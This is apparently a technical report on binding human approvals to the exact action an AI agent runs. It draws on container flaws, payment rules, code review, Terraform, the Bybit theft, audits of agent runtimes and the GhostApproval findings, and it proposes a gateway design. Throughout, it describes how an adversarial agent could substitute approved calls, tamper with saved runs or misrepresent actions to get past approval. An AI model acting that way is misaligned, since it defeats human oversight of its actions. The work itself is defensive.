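Engineers already knew all of these techniques when runc's maintainers disclosed three high-severity flaws on 5 November 2025. Each flaw could let attackers break out of a container and take over the host machine if they could get runc to start containers with specially chosen settings. In two of them, an attacker could make runc attach something sensitive inside a container by replacing a harmless device file with a link just before runc attached it. The third let an attacker redirect data that runc meant to write to system files, including its security settings.

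The maintainers had tried to repair an earlier version of the third flaw in 2019 by making runc confirm that it was writing to a genuine system file. But runc didn't check that the file was the intended one, so an attacker could redirect the write to a different genuine system file. According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory in a public database, the maintainers knew the repair was limited and were working on a fuller one when other people reported the flaw.

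The new repair took more than 20 patches. Runc now uses descriptors for the places where it attaches files, checks that special files are the ones it expects, and opens system files in a way that prevents redirection. The maintainers also audited every other place where runc writes data. Almost three months later, the talk *Path Safety “in the Trenches”* (Sarai, 2026) listed 14 flaws from 2017 to 2025 in which container software had trusted a path that could change. Sarai described the repaired code as "(mostly)" based on descriptors and said the step that hides sensitive files from a container was still not atomic.

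The remaining gap soon led to another flaw. In June 2026, *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) reported that two functions in runc still used ordinary paths. A malicious container image could use them to delete files with one particular name on the host, or to create a few links there. The flaw didn't require a race, and the maintainers rated it as low severity. They fixed it by converting the functions to descriptors. An unreleased Anthropic model had also found the flaw (Anthropic, *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc*), so an AI model that searches for leftovers like this can already find them. Developers of an approval system would have to find every route by which an action can run, because an adversarial agent would need only one that they had missed.

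### Requirements for an approval system

Each repair translates into a requirement that the company could apply to the Northgate payment.

| Repair | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | The stored call identifies its target by something nobody can reassign, such as the bank account number | Other facts change, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid |
| Atomic check and use | The payment service checks the condition and pays in a single operation | The service doesn't check a condition that matters |
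| Private copy | The system copies the call once to storage the agent can't write, and the display, log and payment tool all read that copy | The copied words come to refer to something else |
| Transaction | The final comparison, the update to the invoice and the creation of the payment order all happen together or not at all | The bank sends money that the database can't recall |
| Version check | The approval records the facts the clerk relied on, and the system refuses to pay if any has changed, until the clerk approves again | Nobody listed a relevant fact, or constant edits block the payment |
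| Lock or suspension | Nobody can edit the relevant records by any route from the clerk's review until the payment runs | The lock expires early, or it holds up legitimate changes |

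## How do payment, software and infrastructure systems keep an approval tied to its object?

Banks, programmers and cloud engineers faced much of this problem before AI agents existed, because their systems also let one party propose an action and another approve it. These systems involve a human approver and a delay of minutes or days, so they resemble the clerk's approval more closely than Unix file calls do. Most of them handle substitution well but do less about changed state. In 2025, misrepresentation led to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, even though every signature was valid.

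### Payments: one code for one amount and one payee

When somebody in the EU pays online, the bank usually has to carry out *strong customer authentication*. It asks for at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and the process produces an authentication code. For remote payments, where fraud is more likely, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called *dynamic linking*. Article 5 of the 2018 text has four parts:

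- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage, so the rule covers misrepresentation as well as substitution. Article 4 allows each code to be used only once and requires that nobody can forge a code or work out a new one from an old one.

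The regulation leaves the technology to the banks. One possibility is for the customer's device to compute

code = f(k, amount, payee, n),

where k is a secret key that the device shares with the bank, n is a number that never repeats, and f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The bank does the same calculation on the payment it is about to make. If somebody has changed the payee in the meantime, the two codes differ and the bank refuses to pay.

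The code covers only those two facts, so it doesn't stop the duplicate payment to Northgate. Single-use codes don't help either, because the second payment has its own code. Article 5 also doesn't specify whether the payer must see a name or an account number. A clerk who sees only "Northgate Paper" can't tell that the account is wrong.

When a company pays many suppliers in one batch, the authentication code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a batch contains £1,840 for Northgate and £160 for a courier. Swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees, so a code that met only the literal requirement would remain valid. Somebody asked the European Banking Authority how banks could link a code to a batch when the file might contain thousands of account numbers. A digest of the whole file would provide that link and detect the swap, but the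 clerk would still have to read thousands of lines to know what the digest represented.

The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication in many cases, so there may be no code to link to the payment. The exemptions include repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments of up to €30 (until their total or number reaches a limit), payments that the bank's own analysis rates as low risk, and dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. The corporate exemption could well apply to the company that pays Northgate.

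Another exemption covers payees on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. This works much like an "always allow" button, except that the payer has to authenticate to create or change the list. An agent that prepares payments could use the list but couldn't add its own account to it. Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as the template for approving the actions of AI agents, whose tool calls often have many more details than an amount and a payee.

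### Code review: approving a comparison

Programmers usually keep the official version of a program on a *main branch* and write changes on a separate one. On GitHub, a website that hosts code, the author then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the changes into the main branch. A reviewer reads the *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and approves it. The merge may happen days later, and the author can keep adding code to the branch until then. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker could introduce dangerous code just before the merge.

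GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings for code that changes after approval. One dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the diff at the moment of approval, and if the diff later changes, the approval lapses and nobody can merge until someone approves again. The diff can change when the author adds code or when a colleague merges related work into the main branch.

The other setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest upload, or *push*, to approve it. Earlier approvals stay in force. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. If three people have read 2,000 lines and the author then corrects a spelling mistake, one of them can approve the correction and the other two don't need to review it. But that one person may read only the correction and miss a larger change the author has made since the other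 two reviewed the code. GitHub advises teams to dismiss stale reviews if they worry about "hijacked" pull requests, where someone adds unapproved content to an approved request. The setting also relies on accounts to tell people apart, so it would constrain an agent only if the agent couldn't use a second account with permission to approve.

Even with such settings in place, the link between the approval and the code was looser than it looked. In *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub announced that it was closing three gaps:

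- Users could build the final merge on their own computers and include changes that nobody had reviewed. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents exactly match the merge that GitHub generates.
- An approval could survive a change in the *merge base*, the shared earlier version from which the two branches diverged. GitHub now dismisses the approval if the new base brings in new changes.
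- GitHub pooled approvals from separate pull requests if they contained the same code and had the same destination. A merge could therefore go through although no single pull request had enough approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

In the first case, GitHub compared the approved code with the wrong object, and in the last, it didn't tie the approval to a particular request. Designers of an approval system for agents could easily make either mistake while believing they had tied every approval to an action.

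A diff can also stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose a pull request adds a call to an existing clean-up function, and before the merge somebody else changes that function so that it deletes more files. The diff is unchanged, so the approval stands. GitHub's "strict" status checks offer partial protection by requiring the branch to include the latest main-branch code before it merges, so that automated tests run on the combination. A *merge queue*, which suits busy projects, tests each pull request together with the ones ahead of it. Both methods catch only the problems the tests cover, and neither requires a person to review the combined code.

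An adversarial agent writing the change could exploit two of GitHub's defaults. Administrators are exempt from the rules unless the team applies the rules to them too, so an agent with an administrator's account could ignore them. Anyone with write access to the project can also report the result of a status check, unless the team names the one application whose reports count. Coding agents normally have write access, so a team that relies on tests should make sure the agent can't report their results.

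### Infrastructure: saved plans and digests

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up servers, networks and databases from text files that describe them. Its *plan* step lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete, and its *apply* step makes those changes. A team can save the plan as a file, have a person review it, and apply that same file later. According to HashiCorp's documentation page *terraform apply command*, the file contains the final results of Terraform's planning, and the operator can't add planning options when applying it.

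Terraform keeps a record, called the *state*, of the infrastructure it manages. A saved plan is valid only for the version of the record on which Terraform based it. In a reply to kansberry's forum post *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user called apparentlymart explains the test. Each record has a *lineage*, an identifier that stays the same through all later versions, and a *serial*, a number that rises with each new version. The plan file stores both, and Terraform applies the plan only if

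lineage(plan) = lineage(now) and serial(plan) = serial(now).

This is the version check from the previous section, in a tool that waits for human review. The check is deliberately crude, so if two plans start from the same record and somebody applies one that changes it, the other becomes invalid, even if the plans are unrelated.

However, the test compares two versions of Terraform's own record, which may not reflect changes to the real servers. If an engineer deletes a server through the cloud provider's website, the serial stays the same and the old plan passes. HashiCorp therefore recommends that teams skipping the approval prompt make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. The reviewer may not see such changes either. According to an IBM support page, newer versions of Terraform show outside changes in the plan only if they relate directly to something Terraform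 proposes to modify.

The stale-plan test also doesn't check credentials. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that Terraform can't detect whether the credentials used for the apply step lead to the same resources as those used for the plan. In the earlier notation, the credentials are part of the state s in Bind(a, s).

Terraform also can't check whether anybody reviewed the plan. It treats receiving the plan file as approval, so the team's pipeline has to make sure that file is the one the reviewer read. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one plan to wait at a time, which should prevent mix-ups. But an agent that could write to the place where the file is stored could still replace it with a second plan made from the same record, and that plan would also pass the stale-plan test. To detect the swap, the pipeline would need a private copy of the reviewed file, or at least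 of its digest.

Some workflows don't save a plan. In one workflow on HashiCorp's hosted service, a team can preview the likely changes but can't apply that preview. Terraform makes a new plan when the real run begins, so a person who approved the preview approved a separate plan from the one that runs. HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure has drifted since the preview, Terraform may make changes that nobody had a chance to review.

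A related practice specifies exactly which program a server runs. Engineers package a program and the files it needs into a *container image* and store it in an online registry under a name and a *tag*. HashiCorp's automation guide mentions an image called "hashicorp/terraform:light", where "light" is the tag. The publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time. If an engineer approves an image on Monday and a server fetches it by tag on Friday, the server may receive a different program.

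Engineers can avoid this by deploying an image by its digest, a long string of characters computed from the image's contents. The server checks what it downloads against the digest. Changing a single byte of the image produces a different digest, so the server either gets the approved image or refuses to run it. However, security fixes don't arrive until somebody approves a new digest.

But a digest doesn't help the approver understand what it identifies. A person can't tell from 64 letters and numbers whether they stand for the payroll program or something malicious, so an agent could describe one image and supply the digest of another. The digest also doesn't cover what the program reads after it starts, including its settings, its database and any code it downloads.

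### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures bind an approval to data more tightly than any of these systems. The signer's device computes a digest of the document and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the document has changed, so substituting another document after signing doesn't work. But people don't read raw data, so before signing they have to trust the program that turns it into something readable.

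*What you see is what you sign* (WYSIWYS) is the principle that the text a signer sees should match the data they sign. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the phrase to two of the company's own cryptographers, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, in 1998. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the statement "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. They're right, but a faithful representation is enough for most purposes, so what matters is who controls the program that produces it.

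Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a *cold wallet*, which needed signatures from at least three authorised people before any money could move. The signers viewed proposed transactions and collected signatures through Safe{Wallet}, a web application from another organisation. On 21 February 2025, they approved what looked like a routine internal transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), a report from the security firm NCC Group, explains that the transaction actually gave attackers control of the wallet. The attackers took more than $1.4 billion.

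The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, didn't need to forge a signature. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), they compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to get a disguised transaction proposed. The altered web application behaved normally except when Bybit's signers used it for this wallet. Outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's *smart contracts*, the programs on the blockchain that check signatures and release funds. Bybit (2025) reported that two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in on its own systems.

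The enforcement point worked. The contract checked that the signatures matched the transaction and ran exactly what the signers had signed. The failure was misrepresentation, so stronger binding would have made no difference. Requiring three signers didn't help much either, since all of them apparently relied on the same web application.

The signers had one more chance to catch the problem, on the separate hardware devices that held their keys. But according to the research firm Four Pillars, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that the device showed only "a lot of code". Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved the transaction without carefully checking its contents. They add that it resembled a legitimate one that Bybit had made on 14 January, so even a careful reader could have missed the problem. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits,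 calls this sort of checking "an impossible security burden", and it seems unfair to put most of the blame on the signers.

### What changed after the theft

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. According to Four Pillars, Safe also deleted every pending transaction, since any of them might have been tampered with while waiting, and began to flag transactions that would change the code controlling a wallet.

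Safe also added a check, apparently missing before, that a signature matches the transaction submitted with it. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server had accepted a harmless-looking transaction with a signature that belonged to a different one. Comparing the two would have revealed the mismatch without any knowledge of the attack. Rivas and colleagues tested the server and confirmed that it now rejects such proposals. They caution that attackers who controlled the web page could still have changed what the signers saw.

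Bybit carried out nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 new measures, according to its own account in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). Security experts now supervise its entire authorisation procedure.

Other fixes help signers check what the device displays. OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview* lets a signer recompute a transaction's digest independently and compare it with the one on the hardware device. A match proves that both tools used the same data, but the signer still has to know that the data describe the intended payment. In a guide last updated in April 2026, Safe asks users to check ten fields on the device before they sign, and not to sign anything they can't verify. Few people will check all ten properly for every routine transfer.

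*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a standard that wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched in May 2026 to make such checks easier. Developers publish a *descriptor*, a file with instructions for turning their contract's data into plain language. Independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet selects which reviewers to rely on. Ledger, the hardware maker that began the project, says that the signing device itself verifies this display layer and that the transaction stays unaltered. A compromised web page would then have much less influence over what the signer reads.

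Under the standard, signers trust the descriptor instead of the web page, so a wrong descriptor would mislead the users of every wallet that accepted it. Four Pillars also notes that coverage depends on voluntary participation. If a transaction has no descriptor, the signer may still have to look at code.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, using a contract that can do less. Bybit mostly needed to transfer money, but its wallet could also run arbitrary code from other contracts, and the attackers relied on that ability. A wallet limited to transfers would have been easier to describe truthfully on a small screen. Similarly, an agent's request to "pay this amount to this account" is much easier to display accurately than a request to "run this program".

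### How the systems compare

The table assumes that each system has its stricter settings switched on.

| System | Misrepresentation | Substitution | Changed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment code | The bank must show the amount and payee and protect the display | A new amount or payee invalidates the code, though a batch code need not cover each amount | Not covered |
| GitHub review | GitHub produces the diff from the code, but the author writes the description | A change to the diff cancels the approval | Tests run on the combined code, usually without a second human review |
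| Terraform saved plan | Terraform can display the contents of the plan file | The team's pipeline has to deliver the reviewed file | Terraform refuses the plan if its own record has moved on, but can miss outside changes |
| Image deployed by digest | Not covered | A different image has a different digest | Not covered |
| Signed wallet transaction | Depends on the signing device and any descriptor it uses | Any change invalidates the signature | Largely not covered |

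None of these systems checks everything an approver might care about, but some of the gaps are easy to fill. For example, the company that pays Northgate could combine a payment code with a Terraform-style version number on the invoice to catch the duplicate payment that the code alone would miss.

A system could also delay execution after approval, though whether that would help depends on the rest of the design. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends holding large transfers for a fixed time after approval so that staff can respond to an incident. A longer window favoured the attacker in the Unix results, but Bybit's signatures had already fixed every detail of the transaction, so the attackers would have gained little from extra time, while staff could have inspected the transaction on an unaffected machine.

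A delay also helps only if somebody can cancel the action before the delay ends. Bybit's wallet had neither a delay nor a rule about who could submit a signed transaction. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the transaction themselves.

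## Do current agent products execute what the human approved?

Some agent products execute what the human approved, but others will run a different action if somebody changes the stored one before the agent resumes. Agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, save a pending action much as Terraform saves a plan, but several don't check that the action they are about to run is the one a person approved. In some coding assistants, the approval prompt was already wrong when the person saw it.

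### How an agent stops and starts again

A paused agent usually isn't running, because the framework has saved the run to resume later. One of OpenAI's example programs saves the paused run to an ordinary file and loads it again, with a comment that the loading could happen in "a different process" (a separate running program). Cloudflare's platform for hosting agents offers a type of approval that can wait for "months or years".

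LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, documents the steps in more detail. After the model writes its tool calls, the software checks each one against the developer's rules. If a call needs review, the software saves the run under an ID and halts. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it, or reply in the tool's place. The developer's application then sends that decision back with the same ID, and the run continues.

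When the framework continues after a review, it reruns some of the code, including the rule that decided whether the call needed review. LangChain warns developers that the rule must give the same answer both times. If the rule no longer requires review, the framework ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call.

Suppose the company reviews payments above £1,000, and the £1,840 payment to Northgate is waiting for approval. A manager raises the limit to £2,000. The clerk then notices the invoice is wrong and clicks "reject". If the developer's rule uses the new limit when the run resumes, the payment goes out anyway, without any attack or any change to the payment call.

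### What has to stay fixed

The tool's name and arguments are the obvious things to keep fixed between approval and execution. *Agent interrupts*, a guide to Google's Genkit framework, says that when an application asks Genkit to run a paused tool again, the request must match the original, with its input unmodified. Genkit checks the request against the session's history to guard against forgeries.

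The system also has to apply the decision to the right call. Agno, another framework, can store the approval as a separate database record. One program records the clerk's decision there, and the application then continues the run without sending the decision again. This makes it easier to see who approved what, but the record and the run are stored separately and can become inconsistent.

LangChain's default method matches decisions to calls by their order. If three calls are waiting, the application sends back three decisions in the same order. A newer method gives each call its own identifier. LangChain recommends this method for new agents and plans to make it the default.

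Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, gives a fuller list of what an approval record should contain:

- the tool, every argument that matters, and the target
- who started the task, and which task or session the approval covers
- who approved it, and under which policy
- a number that never repeats, the times of creation and expiry, and whether anybody has used the approval yet
- a digest of the same full description that the approver saw

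An approver may legitimately edit a call's arguments, so the record has to hold the edited version. The rest of the run can change more freely. For example, an agent might read more email while a payment waits, and that is no reason to cancel the payment.

### An audit of ten runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues tested how well ten agent runtimes do this. Kodathala and colleagues first set out seven properties that an approval should have, six of which they used in the audit. They asked whether:

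- the agent is unable to produce or answer the approval itself
- the approval is valid only for the exact action
- it works only once
- trusted code produces what the approver reads
- an outsider could later verify what the person approved
- the runtime limits floods of requests, a problem that belongs with the reliability of the approver

The tests covered nine of the ten runtimes and used a simple stand-in for the model so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's choices. One of the nine, smolagents, had no built-in approval step to test. The tenth runtime, OpenClaw, needs a live model to run, so it was examined only by reading its code.

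For the test of exact actions, they distinguished three kinds of people or programs that might change a call. The first is an approver who edits the arguments, which they didn't count as a fault because it is a legitimate part of the job. The second can resume the run through the runtime's documented interface, and the third can write to the place where the run is stored. A runtime failed if the second kind could change what ran, got a partial mark if only the third could, and passed if neither could.

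They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one got a partial mark and four failed.

| Runtime | Does the approved action stay fixed? | Does an approval work only once? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Not if somebody restores an earlier copy of the run |
| AutoGen, approval gate | Yes | Yes |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Yes, unless somebody can write to the stored session | Not if somebody restores an earlier copy of the run |
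| LangGraph | No | Not if somebody restores an earlier copy of the run |
| Agno | No | Not if somebody restores an earlier copy of the run |
| Pydantic AI | No | Not if somebody restores an earlier copy of the run |
| CrewAI, approval gate | No, but the gap is of low severity | Yes |

In the four products that failed, the change could come from whoever resumed the run, from a stored history, or from other developer code that ran after the approval. Watson found the same basic mistake in system call wrappers. OpenAI's kit avoids it by recording the original arguments and stopping if the new ones differ. AutoGen runs exactly the code that the person approved.

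In five of the runtimes, an approval can be used twice because the record of its use is part of the saved run, and the approval has no expiry date or one-time number of its own. Suppose the payment to Northgate goes out, the server crashes, and a technician restores a copy of the run saved just after the clerk approved the payment. The restored run treats the approval as unused and pays again. LangChain's documentation describes another way a tool can run twice by accident. If an application sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be waiting, so answering those requests again runs the tools again.

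### Approvals that nobody else can verify

None of the runtimes produced a signed record of approval that an outsider could check. They stored approvals as unsigned flags, in effect a note reading "approved: yes". Kodathala and colleagues concluded this from the code and documentation, since there was nothing to measure, and excluded such judgments from their counts.

A signature wouldn't have stopped the wrong payment, as the Bybit case shows, but investigators could establish which transaction Bybit's signers had signed. If the money for Northgate went to a stranger's account, the company couldn't tell from an unsigned flag whether the clerk had approved that account, or anything at all. Anyone who could write to the stored run could also have changed the flag, so the clerk would have no good way to prove they had approved a different payment.

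The audit also treated every approval step that ran inside the agent's own program as one the agent could reach. Kodathala and colleagues left these failures out of the counts too, because they follow from the assumption that the agent controls its own program. A company could avoid the problem by running the approval step on a separate machine.

### How much the audit covers

The ten runtimes are mostly kits for developers, and a careful developer can fix much of what the audit found. Kodathala and colleagues note that developers could display the arguments properly, give each approval a one-time number, and let only a trusted service resume runs. An audit of finished products might therefore find fewer faults, or more if developers introduced new ones. The researchers wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three of the best-known coding agents, but didn't run them.

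Kumar found that some released agent products let an approved action be changed, while the two tested versions of OpenAI's kit rejected altered calls. The audit tested a later version of that kit and got the same result. But Kumar's test didn't cover an attacker who can forge every trusted part of the saved run, including the record used for the comparison. A company that saves its runs in an ordinary file, as in OpenAI's example, still has to keep the agent away from that file.

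Neither study can show how common these faults are. Kumar worked alone and chose products to illustrate different kinds of failure. Results also go out of date quickly. In version 3.1.3, the newest that Kodathala and colleagues tested, Agno had fixed a fault that let the same approval run an action twice without anybody restoring an old copy. A related fault, which let approved actions change, was still there. Earlier published work had reported it in versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues found it in that version and in both later ones they tested.

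Even a mechanism that passes the binding test can mislead the approver. The MCP kit implements the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It passed because the arguments stay on the tool's server, where the person's reply can't alter them. But the server also writes the question that the person sees. In a separate test by Kodathala and colleagues, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both ran after the reply "accept". Under the protocol's specification, developers are already supposed to use a different method for sensitive requests.

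### GhostApproval

In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, a report by the security company Wiz, described a similar problem in six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. These assistants write and edit files on a programmer's computer. A malicious project could lead any of them to write to a file outside the project's folder, through a link that made the file look like part of the project. By changing the right file, an attacker could take control of the computer.

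Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval but showed the harmless-looking name instead of the file that would change. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo the change. Augment didn't ask at all. These last three products had no gap between approval and execution to exploit, because they acted without prior approval.

The misleading prompts are a case of misrepresentation. They showed the action a but not its real target, Bind(a, s₁). The link pointed to the same place before and after the click, so a system that checked only for changes in the target would have found none.

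The software sometimes had information that the approval prompt left out. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the file as a link to a sensitive settings file, but the approval prompt named only "project_settings.json" as the file to edit. Trusted code could have followed the link and shown the real file in the prompt, even if the model hadn't identified it.

Wiz recommends that assistants follow links before they show a prompt, warn the user clearly if the real file is outside the project, and never write before the user approves. The assistant also has to write to the file it showed, without looking up the name again after the user approves.

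### How the companies responded

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, describes the flaw as a missing check on links and tells users to upgrade. It doesn't say whether Amazon Q now asks before it writes. Cursor included its fix in version 3.0. According to Wiz, Google released a fix in May, while the makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had sent no update by the time Wiz published.

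Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, rejected the report in February, telling Wiz, "This falls outside our current threat model." A user who starts Claude Code in a folder must first confirm that they trust the folder. In Wiz's scenario, the user had done that and then approved the edit. Anthropic's position was that Claude Code was not meant to defend against a malicious link inside a folder the user had said they trusted.

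Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the assistant changes another, the user has agreed to something that didn't happen. Wiz called this consent "formally present but substantively empty". It accepted that Anthropic's position was coherent and said it had no definitive answer, but pointed out that most of the companies had treated the problem as a flaw. Wiz isn't a disinterested party. Google was one of the companies that fixed the problem, and it owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes.

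The day before Wiz published, Anthropic added that Claude Code had warned users about such links since version 2.1.32. It said it released that version on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report, after an internal review. Wiz's table lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, so the two accounts seem to conflict. Perhaps the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. According to both, current versions give a warning.

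Anthropic's original argument is reasonable for a folder that a stranger prepared, because the user is better placed than the assistant to decide which projects to trust. It works much less well against an adversarial agent, because a user who trusts a folder hasn't vouched for what the agent later puts there. The official record of Cursor's flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), describes this second threat, in which "a malicious agent" is the attacker and doesn't need a stranger's project. An assessment attached to the record in June listed no known exploitation.

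### An approval that attached to a name

Cursor had already repaired a different fault in 2025. Programmers can add tools to Cursor through a configuration file that lists each tool's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked for approval the first time it encountered a tool. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that the approval applied to the tool's name, so if somebody later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking again.

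The file is often in a project that several people share, so a colleague, or anyone who had taken over a colleague's account, could make the change. Cursor confirmed in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that somebody could exploit the flaw by modifying a file the user already trusted. The approval never expired, so an attacker could make the change at any time while the user kept the tool.

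Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention a fix, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, now cancels the approval and triggers a new approval prompt.

A rule that strict is easy to get right because the software doesn't have to judge which changes matter. The drawback is an occasional unnecessary prompt, which is minor for a file that people rarely edit but would be much worse for something that changes every few minutes. The rule also covers only the text of the configuration, so if the command starts a program stored elsewhere, somebody could update that program without changing the configuration.

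### Tests without a hostile model

In all of this work, the attacker was a researcher playing an outsider or a user with limited permissions. Kodathala and colleagues used a stand-in for the model in their audit, as did Kumar. A stand-in makes sense for testing what the software permits, because a real model's behavior might vary from day to day. But it leaves open whether a real agent would find these faults or try to use them.

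It also doesn't show how many agents could use them. Four runtimes failed the binding test because someone who could resume a run, or whose code ran after the approval, could change the action. In a well-designed product, the company's application resumes the run, and the model has no tool for doing so. An agent limited to preparing invoices might have no way to reach the stored call. But a coding agent can usually run commands on the machine where it works. If the saved runs are on that machine, under the same user account, the agent may be able to read and write them with its existing permissions.

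## Does tying the approval to the exact action stop substitution?

Tying the approval to the exact action stops substitution as long as the agent can't reach the component that checks the approval. Kodathala and colleagues, whose audit found four runtimes that would execute a changed call, also built a defence that blocks changed calls. They call it Agent Step-Up (ASU), where "step-up" means asking for extra proof before a risky action. ASU combines known techniques, and they claim no new cryptography. They wanted a design with proven properties to run their attacks against.

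### How ASU would handle the Northgate payment

Under ASU, the company's agent would hold only a token that identifies its session. A separate machine, the *gateway*, would hold the credentials that move money and act as the enforcement point. The payment would then go through seven steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a call to pay £1,840 to Northgate's account, with an explanation if it likes.
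2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, the *descriptor*. This lists the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and its type, every account or recipient, the session, the person the agent acts for, and the times of issue and expiry. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes the descriptor's digest and applies the company's policy, which allows the call, refuses it or requires approval.
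4. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The clerk opens a page that comes straight from the gateway to the clerk's phone. It shows a *card*, which trusted code produces from the descriptor.
6. If the clerk approves, the phone signs the digest with a *passkey*, a secret key held on the device, and the gateway verifies the signature.
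7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used, in one atomic step, and runs the stored call.

If Δ is the descriptor, its digest is h = H(Δ), where H is a standard function that in practice never gives two inputs the same output. The phone signs

c = H(label, h, id, n, g),

where id is the reference number, n is a number that never repeats, and g is the digest of any standing permission that the clerk grants at the same time. The label marks the result as an ASU approval.

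Suppose the agent waits for the clerk's approval and then asks the gateway to pay £18,400, or to pay a different account. The gateway puts the new call into standard form and computes its digest, h′. Because h′ ≠ h, the gateway refuses the call. The agent would have to submit a fresh request, and the clerk would see a card for £18,400. If the agent sends back only the reference number, the gateway runs its own copy from step 4, which the agent could not edit.

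The gateway also keeps the record of used approvals, so, unlike in five of the audited runtimes, restoring an old copy of the agent's run doesn't make a used approval valid again. Restoring an old copy of the gateway's own database still might, at least until the approval expires. If a company had two gateways, they would need to share one record, or each could accept the same approval once.

Software can write the same call in many ways, such as with its fields in a different order, and each version has its own digest. ASU avoids this with a published scheme that allows only one way of writing the data. UCP's *ap2 mandates*, a specification for online shopping, requires the same scheme because companies keep signed approvals as evidence and may verify them months later, after several systems have passed them along.

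### An approval the agent can't produce

Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who has taken over the agent can't produce the approval, and only if the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. The first condition comes from ordinary login security. A person who types a password and a one-time code into the same fake website gives the attacker both, even though they are meant to be separate proofs. Similarly, a passkey on the agent's own machine adds no independence, because the agent may be able to use it.

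More formally, if the approver is honest, the chance of an action running without either their approval or a standing permission that covers it must be negligible. This must hold against any attacker with realistic computing power who controls everything in the agent's reach. The seven properties behind the audit spell out this requirement, but the audit didn't cover one of them, scope integrity.

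| Property | Requirement | How ASU meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing in the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, disguise or replay the approval | The gateway and phone are separate from the agent's machine, and registering a first passkey takes a one-time token delivered by another route |
| Effect binding | The executed call has the digest that the approver's device signed | The gateway runs only the stored call |
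| Freshness and single use | An approval expires and causes at most one execution | The gateway marks it as used in an atomic step |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code produces the whole card except one labelled box for the agent's explanation, and different calls look different | The card shows each value's type, reveals invisible characters and names every recipient in its title |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider with only the approver's public key can verify what the device signed | The gateway keeps the signature as a receipt |
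| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only calls that match every approved argument, except fields it explicitly frees within a limit | The gateway writes the permission and never frees accounts, recipients, file paths or web addresses |
| Flood resistance | An agent can't get approval by sending many requests | The gateway limits pending requests and locks out an agent after repeated refusals |

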